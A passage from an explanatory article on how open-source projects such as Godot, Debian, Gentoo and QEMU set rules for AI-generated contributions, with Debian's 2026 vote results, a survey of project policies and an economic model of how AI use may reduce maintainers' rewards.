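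Whether or not they use AI, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests now also needs a maintainer's permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Newcomers can start with bug fixes and documentation instead.

The foundation admitted that Godot had been short of reviewers before AI and had "successfully ignored" the problem. It wanted to discourage careless work without losing newcomers who might become maintainers. It argued that volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because they are teaching someone. Ruiz asked what outside code was worth to tldraw, while the foundation was more interested in how contributors might develop.

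As at Ghostty, the rule for newcomers will be easier to enforce than the rules on AI. Deciding whether an AI wrote a "substantial" piece of code still depends on contributors' honesty or on the guesswork that Verschelde found draining. A newcomer could still split a large change into small bug fixes, though those would be quicker to review.

Godot's users mostly seemed pleased. In the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, one user called the barrier to entry "nice and low" and wondered whether similar rules should apply to Godot's add-on store. People who join such threads are mostly enthusiasts, and few of them will have to apply the rules.

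### Debian's two decisions

Debian's volunteers package thousands of other projects' programs into one operating system. An LWN headline of 10 March 2026 said they had decided not to decide on AI-generated contributions. RedMonk had seen some wisdom in waiting, because AI tools were changing monthly and a rule written in January could feel obsolete by June. It also noted that Debian depends on broad agreement among its members and has no single leader who could close the project to outside contributions, as Ruiz did.

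In *Reasonable policy, a lot of people are still gaining experience*, a comment on LWN's article, koverstreet (2026) approved of the non-decision and thought that projects with good tests and documentation would withstand careless contributions. Another reader compared the difference AI makes to the difference between a bow and a machine gun.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) returned to the question, putting eight proposals to a vote of the project's 1,045 developers from 15 to 28 August. Voters ranked the proposals, along with "none of the above", and Debian compared every pair. To win, a proposal had to beat "none of the above" and then each remaining rival. The strictest ban needed three times as many votes as "none of the above", because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's founding promises to its users.

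| Proposal | What it would do | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban through the Social Contract | forbid any AI-assisted contribution | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Allow with conditions | expect disclosure of significant AI use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Reject as far as practical | ask people to avoid AI; require disclosure and human-written messages | 176–230 | 127–272 |
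| Accept for Debian's own work | hold contributors responsible and ask them to label AI-assisted work | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Responsible use (winner) | neither endorse nor prohibit AI; encourage disclosure | 281–126 | |
| A cautious approach | encourage people to avoid AI where practical | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Created by humans | forbid AI output in contributions but allow AI for research | 213–192 | 139–251 |
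| Climate | urge people to avoid AI because of its environmental damage | 225–176 | 154–244 |

Supporters of the strictest ban gave four reasons. It was unclear who owned AI output, and Debian requires clear licences for everything else. Packaging conventions had changed over the years, so an AI would mix old and new ones, and a beginner would not know how to fix the result. Contributors who depended on AI would never learn enough to replace a burnt-out developer. AI companies had overloaded Debian's websites by copying them for training data.

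Even this ban would not have covered the programs Debian packages, because Debian can't tell other projects how to write their code. Debian users would still have run plenty of AI-written software.

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* is right about the outcome, but opinion was more divided than the headline suggests. The "created by humans" option would have kept AI output out of direct contributions. Of the 405 voters with a preference between it and "none of the above", 213 ranked it higher, but voters preferred the winner. The winner's closest contest was with "allow with conditions", which differed mainly in expecting people to disclose significant AI use.

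Under the winning text, contributors must understand, review and test AI output. They should discuss bulk changes with the project beforehand. They may not give outside AI services confidential information, such as details of unfixed vulnerabilities, without permission. Debian takes no position on who owns AI output, so whoever uploads a package has to judge whether its licence is sound.

Debian's resolution depends on people having time to review code. Help Net Security cited an OX Security study of more than 300 code repositories, which found that AI-written code was no worse line for line but that there was too much of it. Debian is better able to take that risk than Godot because established members do much of its work. Those members were also voting on rules for themselves, while tldraw and Godot were mainly making rules for outside contributors. Like Debian, Ghostty trusts its own maintainers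 to use AI.

### Outright bans at Gentoo and QEMU

RedMonk put Gentoo and NetBSD at the strict end of its comparison of policies. Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, treats AI-generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. RedMonk considered enforcement of such bans largely symbolic. Supporters of Debian's strictest ban answered this concern by calling the ban a statement of intent and saying they trusted members to respect it.

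The QEMU project, which makes software that lets one kind of computer imitate another, banned AI-generated code mainly for legal reasons. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code. In *docs*, the proposal for the ban, Berrangé argued that nobody could credibly certify this for AI output while its licensing was unsettled. He expected the legal questions to be resolved eventually and thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax".

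In May 2026 Bonzini proposed in *docs/devel* to relax QEMU's ban, because AI tools had improved and projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. He would allow AI for mechanical changes, tests, documentation, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. If any of this work turned out to be copied, QEMU could easily remove it. Larger changes would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. The limits would also reduce the amount of reviewing.

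Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, supported much of this but questioned whether one maintainer should be able to waive the limit. A maintainer can decide to take on extra reviewing, but copied code is a risk to the whole project. He was also unenthusiastic about AI-written documentation, because only a reader can catch mistakes in it, whereas tests can catch some mistakes in code. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI helps people who are not native English speakers.

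RedMonk had complained in February that the large open-source foundations wrote policies about licences and neglected maintainers' workload. Bonzini's proposal covered both.

### How common these choices are

Most projects have no written rule on AI. Hora and colleagues found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, about 12%. They probably missed some, since they looked only at certain files.

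Of the 281 policies in the study, 42 (15%) forbid AI-written code, and only three mention refusing all outside pull requests because of slop. One of the three is from PocketBase, which, like tldraw, asks people to open an issue and link to their own copy of the code. A project that accepts no outside code has little need for an AI policy, so a count of policies may understate how many projects refuse it.

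Godot's rule against AI-written messages is less unusual. Seventy-eight policies ban AI in comments and discussions, twice as many as allow it, and some of the projects with these bans welcome AI-written code. Only 13 policies explicitly make disclosure voluntary, as Debian does. One is from the database project ClickHouse, which compares AI to a keyboard.

An earlier study by Hora and Robbes (2026), *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. The later figure was 83%, which Hora and colleagues took as a sign that projects were not becoming more restrictive. But the second study covered more projects, including less popular ones, and added 36 well-known projects that the researchers chose. It also counted only bans as restrictions, while the first had counted any discouragement. Comparing the two figures is therefore a poor way to tell whether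 projects have changed their positions. Bonzini proposed relaxing QEMU's ban a month before Godot announced its own.

### An economic model of lost attention

Maintainers wrote these rules to keep out unwanted contributions. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) worry in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that maintainers will also lose attention they want. The four economists work at institutions including Central European University and the Kiel Institute.

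In the paper's model, a developer builds a program without knowing how good it will turn out, then releases it if the reward will justify the work of documenting and maintaining it. The reward, which may be money, reputation or a better job, depends on people who use the program directly. They read its documentation, report bugs and notice what the developer sells. Someone who has an AI agent choose and install the program may not know its name, and brings the developer nothing. But AI also makes new programs easier to build, which encourages developers.

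Koren and colleagues consider a case in which 70% of use goes through AI. Building a program becomes about 12% cheaper, but its author's reward falls by 70%. For as many developers to start projects as before, the reward could fall by at most 11%.

The 84% result follows from this. Let v be the share of use that goes through AI, and x what an AI user brings in compared with a direct user. The number of developers holds steady only if

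(1 − v) + v × x ≥ (1 − v)^0.1

The exponent depends partly on how readily people switch to AI and how much new software builds on old. With v = 0.7, the condition becomes 0.3 + 0.7x ≥ 0.887, so x must be at least 0.84, meaning AI users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users do. If they brought in nothing, 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the program, such as grants or company licences.

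The 70% is only an example, but the result doesn't depend on it much. The same formula gives 88% if AI accounts for 30% of use, and 77% if it accounts for 90%. The exponent matters more. The 84% drops to 72% with the paper's upper estimate for how much new software builds on old. Another estimate behind the exponent comes from a study of video games, because nobody has measured how interchangeable open-source programs are.

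Koren and colleagues cite Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, as evidence of lost attention. Its creator says downloads kept rising while visits to its documentation fell by about 40% and revenue fell by close to 80%. That fits the model well, but one business can't show what happens to projects with other sources of income.

The model also treats each program as the work of one developer, so it can't show whether tldraw or Godot will suffer from turning contributors away. It counts bug reports as part of the attention that rewards maintainers. At curl, AI brought more reports than ever, which meant more work for the security team but no new support contracts in July. InfoQ reported that Koren expects popular projects to keep finding sponsors and small ones to suffer most, but curl's experience suggests that even a very popular project can struggle to find enough sponsors.

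Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with open-source projects based on how much each project is used, as Spotify does with musicians. AI tools can already record which programs they load. The payments could fund the extra reviewers Verschelde asked for, but they would not reduce the number of bad pull requests.
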